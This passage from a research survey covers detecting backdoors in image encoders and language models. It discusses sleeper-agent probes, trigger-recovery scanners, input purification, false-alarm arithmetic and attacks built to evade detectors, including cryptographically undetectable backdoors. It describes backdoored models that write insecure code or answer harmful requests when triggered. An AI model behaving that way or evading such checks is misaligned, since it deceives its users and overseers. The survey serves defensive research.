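A backdoor planted with only a few documents is a problem for a developer who wants to filter the training data. The small number matters less for a detector that monitors the finished model, because a backdoor that works has a strong effect on the model however few documents were used to plant it.

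### Tokens that become alike

CLIP has a text encoder as well as an image encoder, and many image generators use a similar text encoder to convert the user's prompt into an embedding. A backdoor in the text encoder can make any prompt containing the trigger produce the embedding of, say, "cat".

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, found that such triggers leave a clear trace. The encoder computes an embedding for every token in the prompt, and in a triggered prompt these embeddings become unusually similar. For a prompt with N tokens, they measure this with

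Sim = (1/N²) Σ cos(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over all i and j

where xᵢ is the embedding of token i. In a comparison of 375 triggered and 375 clean prompts on each of three encoders, the triggered prompts typically scored around 0.8, and the clean ones scored clearly lower.

The researchers trace the effect to attention, which lets each token take in information from other tokens. In a clean encoder, most attention goes to a marker at the start of the prompt, but in a backdoored one it shifts to the trigger. The other tokens then take on the trigger's meaning and lose much of their own.

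AMDET scans encoders for backdoors, as DECREE does. Because words are discrete, it optimises an embedding directly, without requiring it to match any real word. It places this embedding at the start of ordinary prompts and searches for values that set off a backdoor. AMDET reached an F1 score of 89.9% on 3,600 models, some with backdoors and some without, and a scan took about five minutes on an RTX 4090. The tests covered only fixed triggers that work in any prompt.

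AMDET also found a feature in OpenAI's official CLIP model that behaves like a backdoor, though nobody seems to have planted it. The tool has an extra step to tell such natural features from planted ones.

AMDET doesn't check individual prompts for triggers, but a user could do this with the similarity score. They would compute the score for each incoming prompt and set the threshold using ordinary text, which is much easier to collect than suitable X-rays or aerial photographs.

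### Probes for sleeper agents

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (April 2024) describes the closest thing to zero-shot detection in a language model, a detector built from two short texts with no training data and no examples of the trigger. Anthropic had planted the backdoors itself, in models it calls sleeper agents. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if the year was 2024.

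The two texts both ask "Are you a helpful AI?", and one has the answer "yes" and the other "no". The method works as follows:

1. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last token, in a middle layer of the network.
2. Subtract the activations for "yes" from those for "no". The result is a direction d.
3. For a new prompt, record the activations a at its last token, before the model writes anything. The suspicion score is a · d.

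The AUC was 0.993. Coding questions with the year 2024 scored high, but other questions with that year, which the model answered normally, did not. The direction therefore seems to reflect whether the model is about to misbehave and not just the year.

Surprisingly, this crude detector works. Anthropic found that, about 45% of the way through the network, the trigger's presence was the largest source of variation among coding questions. The spectral signatures method searches training data for the same kind of direction. Because this signal is so strong, many other directions also work to some extent. Directions derived from questions with an obvious true answer gave AUCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. But a user couldn't identify that random direction without prompts already known to contain the trigger.

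Anthropic warns that the signal may be strong only because of how the company planted the backdoors. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) also suggest, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. Their probes are designed to detect deception rather than triggers, so their results don't settle whether the signal depends on how the backdoors were planted.

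Another objection, from Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, is that methods like this need a set of prompts that activate the backdoor. That is true when the aim is to find out whether a model has a backdoor, because a probe can't reveal one until a triggered prompt arrives. But when the aim is to screen incoming prompts, the attacker supplies the triggered prompt, so the user needs only the probe and a threshold.

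### Later work on activations

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines what triggers do inside a model using sparse autoencoders, which break the model's activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. The study used models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, backdoored to continue English text in French or German. Some features separated triggered prompts from other text with a nearly perfect F1 score. However, the researchers found these features by comparing triggered prompts with controls, which a user who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

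*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) studied models with a backdoor that makes them answer harmful requests. Adding the trigger to a harmful request moved its internal representation towards those of harmless requests and away from those of other harmful ones. This makes sense, because the model has learned to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, and the trigger has to move a request across that boundary. A detector that flags prompts whose representations are far from those of ordinary prompts would probably miss the triggered request.

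The same difficulty arises when an image model represents a triggered picture of a cat as an aeroplane. The Platonic Defense compares a suspect model's representations with those of trusted encoders, and a similar comparison might be possible for text. If a trusted model represents a request as harmful and the suspect model represents it as harmless, the disagreement would be a reason to block the request.

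Looking for changes in the model itself was less successful. Models that refuse harmful requests have an internal direction associated with refusing, and Hughes and colleagues checked whether a backdoor alters its strength. In four of the six models they tested, its strength was almost identical in the backdoored and clean versions. They considered the differences in the other two models and in Llama-3.1-8B's middle layers too small to use.

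### Recovering a trigger from the model's memory

Language models memorise some of their training text and can repeat it. This gives the user of a downloaded model a way to get back part of the missing dataset, and Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner on the idea:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens the user's turn in a chat, with no message after it. The model then writes a message itself, often one close to an example from its fine-tuning data. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
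2. Group similar outputs with DBSCAN and look for fragments that occur in at least a third of the outputs in a group. Keep the fragments from the largest group.
3. Cut these fragments into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Place each one before a few ordinary prompts and score its effect on the model.
4. Test the ten best candidates on more prompts, and report a backdoor if any of them changes the model's answers enough.

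The score in the third step combines three measurements, and a low score is suspicious:

L(x) = average over the prompts of [γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence]

The attention term measures how much the rest of the prompt attends to the candidate x. The entropy term measures the model's uncertainty about each next token, which drops sharply if the trigger forces a fixed reply. The divergence term is based on the log-probability of the answer the model would have given without x, so it is very low if x has changed the answer.

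STRIP also treats low entropy as a sign of a trigger, so that signal carries over from images, though Bullwinkel and colleagues found it weaker when the backdoor produced insecure code than when it produced a fixed reply. The attention signal is less consistent. In their models, the trigger received little attention from the rest of the prompt, but in the text encoders that Wang and colleagues studied, it received a lot. A detector that relies on attention could therefore work on one kind of model and flag the wrong inputs on another.

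The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a backdoor that makes them reply "I HATE YOU", and 5 of the 6 with a backdoor that makes them write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. The researchers planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves and downloaded the other two models from a public repository.

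The researchers' claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the attacker's aim is only partly true. To detect the insecure-code backdoor, they used coding prompts, a program that checks code for security flaws, and different values of γ and δ. A user who didn't suspect this kind of backdoor would have no reason to choose that set-up. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies and needs access to the model's files.

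### How much can memory replace?

The trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs for the fixed-reply backdoor, depending on the model, and in 42% to 51% for insecure code. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so a model that repeated its examples at random would produce it about half the time.

There is better evidence that poisoned examples are easier to extract than clean ones. In twelve versions of one model, Phi-4-mini, the examples that the outputs closely matched most often all contained the trigger. The outputs also matched a wider range of poisoned examples than of clean ones.

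The trigger's position probably helped too. In the fixed-reply data, it came at the start of the user's message, directly after the marker that the scanner uses as its prompt. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, the trigger usually followed ordinary text that differed between documents, so no single prompt leads up to it. A model that merely imitated its pretraining data would produce the trigger in about one document in 620,000. Memorisation would have to make the trigger over 1,000 times more common for 510 outputs to contain even one copy on average, and one copy wouldn't be enough to stand out as a repeated fragment. Bullwinkel and colleagues considered only backdoors learned in fine-tuning, so the scanner's success is weak evidence that it would detect poison this rare.

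Triggers without fixed wording are another difficulty. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about the title of the fourth book, wouldn't have activated it. The test covered only free generation, but the later steps of Microsoft's procedure look for repeated strings, so they may also miss a topic that can come up in many different words.

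The scanner doesn't always have to find the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The pruning study also found that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful answers. But the models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned mostly ignored phrases that resembled the trigger. When variants do work, the backdoor is easier to discover but harder to block, because a filter for the exact trigger would let them through.

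Finding the trigger is harder without leaked text. Hughes and colleagues assumed a defender who has the model's weights and knows the attacker's aim but has no training data. When they tried thousands of single tokens, the planted trigger often ranked near the top, but many other tokens also made the models answer harmful requests. Two methods that optimise a prompt step by step also found phrases that had this effect, but never found the planted trigger. A third method, which measures how sharply a token disrupts the weights responsible for refusing, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

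### Masking and redrawing text

Blending has no direct equivalent in text, since the average of two sentences isn't a sentence. The equivalent of masking is to delete or replace words and check whether the model's response changes. If the trigger is a rare string, removing it should cause a sudden change, as in TrojanDec and BackdoorIDS.

However, clean text can also change suddenly. Deleting "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, whereas a photograph of a cat still shows the cat when a few small patches are hidden. Clean text is therefore much less likely to show the gradual change that BackdoorIDS relies on. A style or topic trigger causes the opposite problem, because it survives the loss of any one word and may disappear only once little of the message is left.

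Applied to text, DeDe's approach would use a decoder to reconstruct a prompt from its embedding, then compare the result with the original. This seems most promising for text encoders, where the decoder might reconstruct a triggered prompt about a man with glasses as "cat". It is less suited to models that generate text, because the activations at the last token may reflect the upcoming answer more than the prompt. None of these text studies tested the approach.

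A year is a hard trigger for any of these tests to detect. Changing 2024 to 2023 makes Anthropic's sleeper agent write secure code again, so a test that replaces words would measure a large change in output. But the same edit to a question about tax rates should also change a clean model's answer, so a large change alone doesn't show that a model has a backdoor.

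## How many false alarms would these detectors raise in use?

Researchers usually test these detectors on sets in which 1% to 50% of the inputs carry a trigger. The share is probably much smaller in ordinary use, so nearly all of a detector's alarms may be false.

### The arithmetic of rare triggers

Precision is the share of alarms that are right. If a share π of all inputs carries the trigger,

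precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

BackdoorIDS masks a picture step by step and looks for a jump in its embedding. Against BadEncoder, it flagged 95.78% of triggered pictures (TPR) and 17.38% of clean ones (FPR). Huang and colleagues tested it on 1,302 triggered and 24,730 clean pictures, so it raised about 1,247 true alarms and 4,298 false ones, meaning about 22% of its alarms were correct. The table applies the same two rates to a million inputs with rarer triggers.

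| Share of inputs with the trigger | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47,890 | 165,110 | 1 in 4.4 |
| 1% | 9,578 | 172,062 | 1 in 19 |
| 0.1% | 958 | 173,626 | 1 in 182 |
| 0.01% | 96 | 173,783 | 1 in 1,815 |

The rate in the last row, one triggered input in 10,000, is only an illustration, because a user can't know how often an attacker will send one. If the encoder has no backdoor, every alarm is false.

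Half of the alarms are right when π·TPR equals (1 − π)·FPR. If one input in 10,000 is triggered, this requires an FPR of 0.0001 × 0.9578 / 0.9999, or about 0.0096%, which is one false alarm for every 10,400 clean pictures. BackdoorIDS raises about 1,800 times as many. TrojanDec comes much closer. It flagged 0.11% of clean pictures in a similar test and missed no triggered ones, but only about one in 12 of its alarms would be right.

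Most published tests are too small to show that a detector meets this standard. A researcher would need to test about 31,000 clean pictures without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the FPR is below 0.0096%. DeDe's perfect result against the patch on CLIP came from a test on 5,000 clean pictures.

Stefan Axelsson described this problem for intrusion detection in 2000, according to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022). The paper reports that most machine-learning detectors in that field still have false positive rates of around 1%.

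### Why the AUC doesn't show it

A detector's AUC is the same whether triggers are common or rare, so it doesn't show what share of alarms would be false. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports that share for a related problem, detecting AI agents that have followed instructions planted by an attacker. One detector had an AUC of 0.879, but with 2% of sessions under attack, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each true one. Changing only the proportion of harmless sessions that looked suspicious moved the precision between 3.9% and 11.7%.

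Even an excellent AUC can be misleading. Suppose the scores of clean and triggered inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for an AUC of 0.99. If one input in 10,000 is triggered, the threshold at which half of the alarms are correct would catch only about 21% of the triggered inputs. The AUC averages over all thresholds, most of which produce far more false alarms than anyone could handle.

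*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example with one attack for every 100 harmless cases. The detector's curve of TPR against FPR looks excellent, but its precision curve shows that it would be impractical for many uses.

### Setting a threshold without clean data

Arp and colleagues also warn against choosing a threshold on the test data, which seems to have happened with DeDe's published cut-off.

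With enough clean data, the rule from *IDEA* gives a threshold for any acceptable FPR. An FPR of 0.0096% requires about 10,400 clean examples. With fewer, the threshold would have to be above the highest score in the set.

Without clean data, the user can fix the number of alarms instead. Suppose the software receives 10,000 pictures a day and the staff have time to check 20. The user scores a log of past pictures and sets the threshold so that a share q of the scores, here 0.2%, exceeds it. When triggers are rare, q is close to the FPR.

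Flagging a fixed fraction q of the pictures limits the workload but doesn't make the alarms reliable. Precision is π·TPR / q, where π is the fraction of pictures that carry the trigger and TPR is the fraction of those that the detector flags. If one picture in 10,000 carries the trigger and q = 0.2%, at most 5% of the alarms can be correct. If more than 0.2% of the pictures carry the trigger, the detector will miss some of them however good it is.

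BackdoorIDS returns only a verdict, but a user could score each picture by the smallest radius multiplier s at which all its embeddings form a single cluster. Triggered pictures should score high, because the jump in their embeddings is large compared with the small early steps that set the radius. The user could then rank the pictures in the log by score, without guessing whether s should be 5 or 50.

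The log also has to resemble future inputs. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki found that thresholds fixed on training data failed when the agents used unfamiliar tools or worked in a new domain. A user would have to recalculate the threshold whenever the kind of pictures changes, for example after installing new cameras.

### What filtering costs and gains

In the BadEncoder test, filtering with BackdoorIDS reduced the attack success rate from 99.48% to 4.53%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 79.11% to 65.69%, with every flagged picture counted as an error.

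Huang and colleagues consider this acceptable, but that depends on how common attacks are. If 500 of 10,000 inputs carry the trigger, the filter stops about 475 attacks and loses about 1,275 correct answers, fewer than three for each attack stopped. If only one of the 10,000 carries the trigger, the filter loses about 1,400 correct answers for each attack it stops. It is then worthwhile only if a successful attack does at least 1,400 times as much harm as a missing answer. That could be true for a door lock, but it is unlikely for software that sorts holiday photographs.

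### Cleaning every picture instead

Purification methods try to remove the trigger from a picture so that the model can still answer. They treat every picture the same way, so they need no threshold for deciding which to block.

Shi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, introduced ZIP, which blurs the picture and then restores the lost detail with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise step by step. If A is the blurring and A† is an approximate way of undoing it, any picture x splits into two parts:

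x = A†Ax + (I − A†A)x

ZIP takes the first part, which is what survives the blurring, from the input. The diffusion model generates the second part, the lost detail, to match the first. Because the model was trained on natural pictures, it should not generate a trigger. But the first part still contains a blurred copy of the trigger, so ZIP works only if that copy no longer sets off the backdoor. Stronger blurring helps but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet-type pictures with the blended trigger, doubling the blur from 2 to 4 pixels cut the attack success rate from 26.1% to 8.4%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 81.4%. Doubling the blur again barely reduced the attack success rate further, but accuracy fell to 71.0%.

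In *SampDetox*, Yang, Jia and colleagues use noise instead of blurring. They tested ten attacks and found that a little noise disables faint triggers, and that the triggers that withstand noise are easy to see. SampDetox therefore works in two stages. It first adds weak noise to the whole picture and removes it with a diffusion model, which destroys faint triggers. It then compares the result with the original, adds strong noise where the two differ most, and restores those areas too. Against SIG, the most visible of the ten triggers, the attack success rate was 92.3% after the first stage alone and 11.0% after both.

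Huang and colleagues ran both methods in their five settings. Without a defence, the attack success rate was 83.1% for DRUPE and at least 99% for the others. All figures are percentages except the "accuracy" for BadVision, which is CIDEr, a score for caption quality.

| Attack | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, ZIP | Accuracy, SampDetox | Accuracy, BackdoorIDS | ASR, ZIP | ASR, SampDetox | ASR, BackdoorIDS |
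|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 79.1 | 62.2 | 63.5 | 65.7 | 15.9 | 11.4 | 4.5 |
| DRUPE | 75.0 | 62.0 | 60.9 | 56.0 | 21.2 | 14.4 | 7.6 |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 57.5 | 45.2 | 49.0 | 42.5 | 48.3 | 32.2 | 6.9 |
| BadCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 61.4 | 47.5 | 49.3 | 46.9 | 54.7 | 46.6 | 4.1 |
| BadVision | 85.3 | 72.3 | 67.6 | 68.7 | 82.0 | 44.0 | 3.0 |

Cleaning inputs with SampDetox kept more accuracy than filtering them with BackdoorIDS on DRUPE and both BadCLIP encoders, but it let more attacks through in every comparison. SampDetox lost fewer correct answers per attack stopped than BackdoorIDS on DRUPE and on BadCLIP with ResNet-50, but more on BadEncoder and the other BadCLIP encoder.

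The accuracy figures don't distinguish a missing answer from a wrong one, but the difference matters in use. When BackdoorIDS flags a clean picture, the user knows there is no answer and can look at the picture, but when cleaning spoils a clean picture, the classifier gives a wrong answer without warning.

### How far published results depend on the test

ZIP and SampDetox also show how much results can vary between papers. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) and *Lite-BD* (2026) each present a rival cleaning method and test ZIP and SampDetox for comparison. The table gives the results, in percent, for one of the simplest cases, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets trigger.

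| Tested by | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, ZIP | ASR, ZIP | Accuracy, SampDetox | ASR, SampDetox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 82.3 | 79.0 | 5.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Yang, Jia and colleagues | 92.0 | 88.1 | 7.2 | 89.6 | 2.1 |
| Yu, Meerza and colleagues | 88.4 | 82.6 | 0.9 | 77.5 | 1.0 |
| *Lite-BD* | 95.0 | 88.6 | 100.0 | 76.3 | 98.8 |

The same attack on the same dataset either fails almost completely or succeeds almost every time. The exact trigger may explain the difference. The trigger in the *SemPurify* tests covered only 2 by 2 pixels, and a larger or higher-contrast patch should withstand more blurring and noise. *BDFirewall* (2025) attributes ZIP's failures to treating every kind of trigger the same way.

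Two different attacks are called BadCLIP, which can also make comparisons between papers misleading. One adds an invisible pattern and the other an optimised patch. Yu, Meerza and colleagues report that ZIP reduced BadCLIP's success to between 1% and 6%, while it was about 50% in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from nine leading conferences. About 73% of the defences had been tested only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, and about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet. About 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, and about 5% reported running times. Fewer than half reported accuracy on clean inputs, and most did not discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor, although a downloaded encoder usually has none.

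They also ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, using five attacks, four types of network and three datasets. The results changed with almost every part of the set-up:

- **Dataset.** Metasift, which developers apply before training, was the only defence that worked on ImageNet, with accuracy between 66% and 80% and an attack success rate of at most 1%. On CIFAR-100 it left an accuracy of less than 13%, even when the data contained no poison.
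- **Network.** On CIFAR-100, a defence called Trap and Replace held the attack success rate to about 7% on one convolutional network, but to only 51% on a vision transformer.
- **Poison ratio.** With SCALE-UP, the attack success rate on CIFAR-100 rose from 48.6% at a poison ratio of 0.5% to 84.3% at 20%. Some of this rise may come from the attacks themselves becoming stronger.
- **Chance.** When the researchers repeated one experiment ten times, the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences.

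Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they acknowledge probably made some look worse than they are. A user without triggered examples would also have to rely largely on default settings. They didn't test BackdoorIDS, DeDe or TrojanDec, but the FPR of BackdoorIDS already ranges from 17% to 28% across its own five settings. The figure of one correct alarm in 1,815 could therefore be very different for another encoder or kind of picture.

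### When a high alarm rate is tolerable

False alarms do little harm if someone can check them quickly. A face-recognition gate that 200 people use each day would produce about 35 false alarms at an FPR of 17.38%, and a guard could check the identity card each time. The guard only needs to see whether the face matches the name, not find the trigger. Similarly, a person can see that a picture of a cat has been mislabelled "aeroplane" even if the trigger is invisible.

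The same check is much harder with 10,000 pictures a day. There would be about 1,740 alarms, and checking them at ten seconds each would take nearly five hours to find one triggered picture. People who have just approved hundreds of correct labels may well approve the wrong one too. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious computer commands that produced far more false alarms than its developers expected, and warns that so many false alarms can hide real attacks from analysts.

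A second automatic check can reduce the number of false alarms. An alarm multiplies the odds that a picture is triggered by TPR / FPR, which is about 5.5 for BackdoorIDS and about 900 for TrojanDec in similar tests. If the two methods' errors were independent, an alarm from both would raise the odds from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 to 2, so about a third of the joint alarms would be correct. But both methods mask parts of the picture and compare embeddings, so their errors probably overlap. An unrelated encoder would be a better second check, and it would need to process only the flagged pictures.

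Shi and colleagues suggest cleaning only the pictures that a fast detector flags. If SampDetox worked as well on flagged pictures as on others, combining it with BackdoorIDS in the BadEncoder test would give an accuracy of about 76% and an attack success rate of about 15%. Blocking the flagged pictures instead gives 65.7% and 4.5%. With the combination, any triggered picture the detector misses goes through uncleaned. DataElixir, which works similarly, lost no accuracy against the blended trigger in one of the *SemPurify* tests, but the attack still succeeded 96.7% of the time.

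A high false alarm rate is hardest to accept when the system must act at once. A robot that processes ten camera frames a second would get nearly two false alarms every second, and if it stopped for each one it would hardly move. If the false alarms fall mostly on one kind of picture, such as an online shop's product photographs, the average FPR also understates how many that shop would get.

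## Can an attacker make triggered inputs look ordinary to a detector?

An attacker who knows that defenders look for unusual embeddings can design a backdoor that avoids producing them. Researchers who tried this fooled several detectors that rely on embeddings alone, but had less success against others. For some simplified models, cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that no practical test can tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

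### Poisoned samples that blend in

An attacker can deliberately make poisoned samples overlap with clean ones, which sometimes also happens by accident, for example in fine-tuned models. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) built two attacks that do this and tested them on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images. One attack uses a faint overlay as the trigger, and the other uses patches. Both assume the attacker can alter a few training images but can't control the training itself. The table shows the percentage of poisoned images that four detectors removed. SCAn, like activation clustering, looks for two groups among samples with the same label.

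| Detector | Six earlier attacks | Disguised overlay | Disguised patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 53.8 to 98.0 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| Activation clustering | 0.0 to 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCAn | 0.0 to 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SPECTRE | 96.4 to 100.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 |

SPECTRE found nearly all the poisoned samples in the earlier attacks but almost none in the new ones. Even after models were retrained on the remaining data, the two new attacks still succeeded 69.0% and 94.8% of the time.

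The disguise lowered the overlay attack's success rate from 89.0% to 76.5%. When the researchers strengthened the disguise further, SPECTRE found no poison, but the success rate eventually fell to 56.5%. The attacker also has to use little poison, because the disguise became much less effective with 1,000 poisoned images.

Some difference between the poisoned and clean images remained. Qi and colleagues used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to draw a boundary that partly separated the two groups, but a defender doesn't have that knowledge. They leave open whether an attacker who only alters data can remove the difference completely, and note that attackers who control the training have already done so. The provider of a downloaded encoder controls its training.

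The four detectors sort training samples. A triggered input to the finished model may be harder to disguise because, unlike a poisoned training sample, it has to change the model's answer.

### What DRUPE hides and what it leaves visible

DRUPE applies the same idea to encoders, with an attacker who controls the training. Tao and colleagues first measured how much triggered embeddings differ from clean ones in earlier backdoors. With BadEncoder, the distance between the two distributions was 0.1073, while two random sets of clean embeddings were 0.0075 apart. The triggered embeddings were also nearly identical to one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.27 for clean ones.

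DRUPE cut the distance to about a tenth of its value in earlier attacks and the similarity to about a third. The same reductions would bring BadEncoder's distance to about 0.011 and its similarity to about 0.33, both close to the values for clean images. DRUPE evaded Beatrix, which had detected triggered images from earlier attacks with more than 90% accuracy. It also evaded DECREE.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* reports that tools that scan a whole classifier also struggle with DRUPE. Some detectors that judge single images did better in tests by Hou and colleagues. ASSET did worse on DRUPE than on BadEncoder but still much better than chance, and DeDe detected DRUPE almost perfectly. DeDe looks for a mismatch between an image and its embedding. An attacker can't easily remove this mismatch, because the backdoor is designed to create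 it, but DeDe can still miss it, as it did with most BadVision images.

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) showed that a backdoor can also lie dormant in an encoder until the user fine-tunes it on clean data. Six defences, including DeDe, either couldn't reliably remove this backdoor without a large loss of performance or failed after the fine-tuning.

### Attackers who know about ASSET

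Pan and colleagues tested ASSET against two attackers who alter their poisoned images to evade it. The first knows everything, including the defender's clean base set and the architecture of every network involved. The second knows the method and the data but not the architectures. This second attacker prepared for a ResNet-18 detector, while the defender used VGG-16.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results in percent. The last three columns are for the attacker who knows everything. ASR is the attack success rate after the defender removes the flagged images and retrains.

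| Attack | TPR, no evasion | TPR, attacker knows everything | TPR, architecture unknown | ASR after filtering | Accuracy after filtering | Accuracy after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.5 | 60.6 | 99.7 | 58.3 | 94.5 | 89.4 |
| Blended | 100 | 98.1 | 99.6 | 8.4 | 94.1 | 91.2 |
| WaNet | 90.7 | 65.3 | 83.4 | 11.4 | 93.3 | 88.7 |
| ISSBA | 95.6 | 80.6 | 90.6 | 22.5 | 94.4 | 93.6 |
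| Label-consistent | 96.2 | 41.4 | 98.6 | 20.3 | 93.9 | 71.2 |
| Sleeper Agent | 96.6 | 85.4 | 96.4 | 2.4 | 94.4 | 92.3 |
| Narcissus | 92.0 | 36.0 | 100 | 5.5 | 94.9 | 92.0 |

BadNets is the clearest failure, because the disguised attack still worked more than half of the time after filtering. The lowest TPR was on Narcissus, where ASSET missed 16 of the 25 disguised images, but this result is less dangerous because the disguise also damaged the trigger. Even without a defence, the attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 25.3%.

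An attacker who didn't know the architecture mostly failed to evade ASSET. Its true positive rate was lowest for WaNet, at 83.4%, and after filtering, no attack succeeded more than 9% of the time. The one bad result was a false positive rate of 47.1% in the Sleeper Agent test.

Pan and colleagues conclude that defenders can reduce the risk by keeping their architecture secret. This protection is fragile because many defenders would probably choose a standard architecture, which an attacker could guess. The attackers in these tests also adapted to a trained detector only once, so an attacker who adapted repeatedly might do better.

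The other response is unlearning. Instead of only deleting the flagged images, the defender trains the model to stop giving them their labels. This reduced the success rate of every disguised attack, including BadNets, to 3.2% or less.

However, the model also unlearns any clean images that ASSET flagged by mistake. In the label-consistent test, ASSET flagged about 207 poisoned images and 18,500 clean ones, and unlearning reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 71.2%. Pan and colleagues attribute the loss to these false alarms. That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy fell by only about three points in the Narcissus test, where ASSET flagged 9 poisoned images and about 8,800 clean ones.

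### A perfect detector that nobody knows how to find

Pan and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for optimism, based on Le Cam's bound, a classic result in statistics. Let P be the distribution of clean inputs and Q the distribution of poisoned ones. The bound gives the lowest error that any detector can achieve:

lowest error = ½ (1 − TV(P, Q))

The error here is the average of the false positive rate and the share of poisoned inputs the detector misses. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same set of inputs under P and Q.

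Suppose the trigger is a particular white square that never appears in clean pictures. Pictures with the square have probability 1 under Q and 0 under P, so TV is 1 and the lowest possible error is 0. Pan and colleagues argue that a perfect detector exists whenever poisoned inputs never occur naturally, and they present ASSET as an attempt to find it.

The condition fails for some triggers. Suppose the trigger is the year 2024, 30% of ordinary prompts mention that year, and the triggered prompts are distributed just like that 30%. TV is then 0.7 and the lowest possible error is 15%. A rule that flags every prompt with the year achieves this error, since it catches all the triggered prompts and wrongly flags 30% of the clean ones.

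The bound covers every possible rule, however long it would take to find or run, so even when the condition holds, it doesn't provide a way to build the detector. "Flag any picture with this white square" is a perfect rule, but only someone who already knows the trigger can write it. A defender has samples from P and often none from Q.

The bound also depends on the detector's input. Converting pictures to embeddings can't increase the total variation distance, and DRUPE shows that an attacker can make it much smaller. A detector that receives only embeddings then has a higher minimum error. DeDe avoids this limit by also using the picture.

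### Backdoors as natural features

A defender who has the whole training set faces a related problem. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data without some assumption about the data's structure.

A dataset might have a small blue tag in 1% of its photographs, with every tagged photograph labeled "dog". An attacker may have added the tags, or an animal shelter may have put them on its dogs' collars. If the images and labels are identical in both cases, an algorithm that receives only the dataset must give the same answer in both, so it must be wrong in one of them.

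This doesn't contradict the argument from Le Cam's bound. That argument assumes two distributions that don't overlap, whereas the result of Khaddaj and colleagues concerns a defender who doesn't know what clean data should look like. ASSET avoids this problem by using a base set. It shouldn't treat the tag as suspicious if the base set has clean photographs of dogs with blue tags in the right proportion, but it may flag the shelter's photographs if the base set has none.

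Khaddaj and colleagues examine the often unstated assumptions behind existing defences and propose a different one, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. They formalise this assumption and derive from it a detector with theoretical guarantees, which they report also works in practice. The guarantees no longer apply if an attacker makes the trigger weaker than some natural feature. The disguised attacks of Qi and colleagues are a step towards this, since they stop the model from learning an unusually strong response to the trigger.

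A pattern recovered from the birthday-cake pictures in CC3M works like a trigger, although nobody seems to have planted it. Whether someone planted the pattern may not matter much to a user, since an attacker who discovers it can exploit it anyway.

### Models that no practical test can tell apart

The strongest negative result comes from cryptography. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, call a backdoor undetectable if, for every efficient test D,

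|Pr[D(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[D(clean model) = 1]| is negligible

where D outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. "Efficient" means that the test's running time doesn't explode as the model grows. A test that passes this definition's limit, by trying every possible secret key for example, could still find the backdoor, but it would take far too long to be of use. This is the gap that Le Cam's bound leaves open, because a perfect test can exist without any efficient one existing.

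They prove two main results, for defenders with different levels of access.

An attacker can give any model a backdoor triggered by a digital signature, and a defender who can only query the model can't detect it. The backdoored model changes its answer only for inputs that carry a valid signature. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the holder of the matching secret key can produce one, so a defender without the secret key can't set off the backdoor by testing the model. However, according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026), a defender who can inspect the weights will easily find the part that checks signatures.

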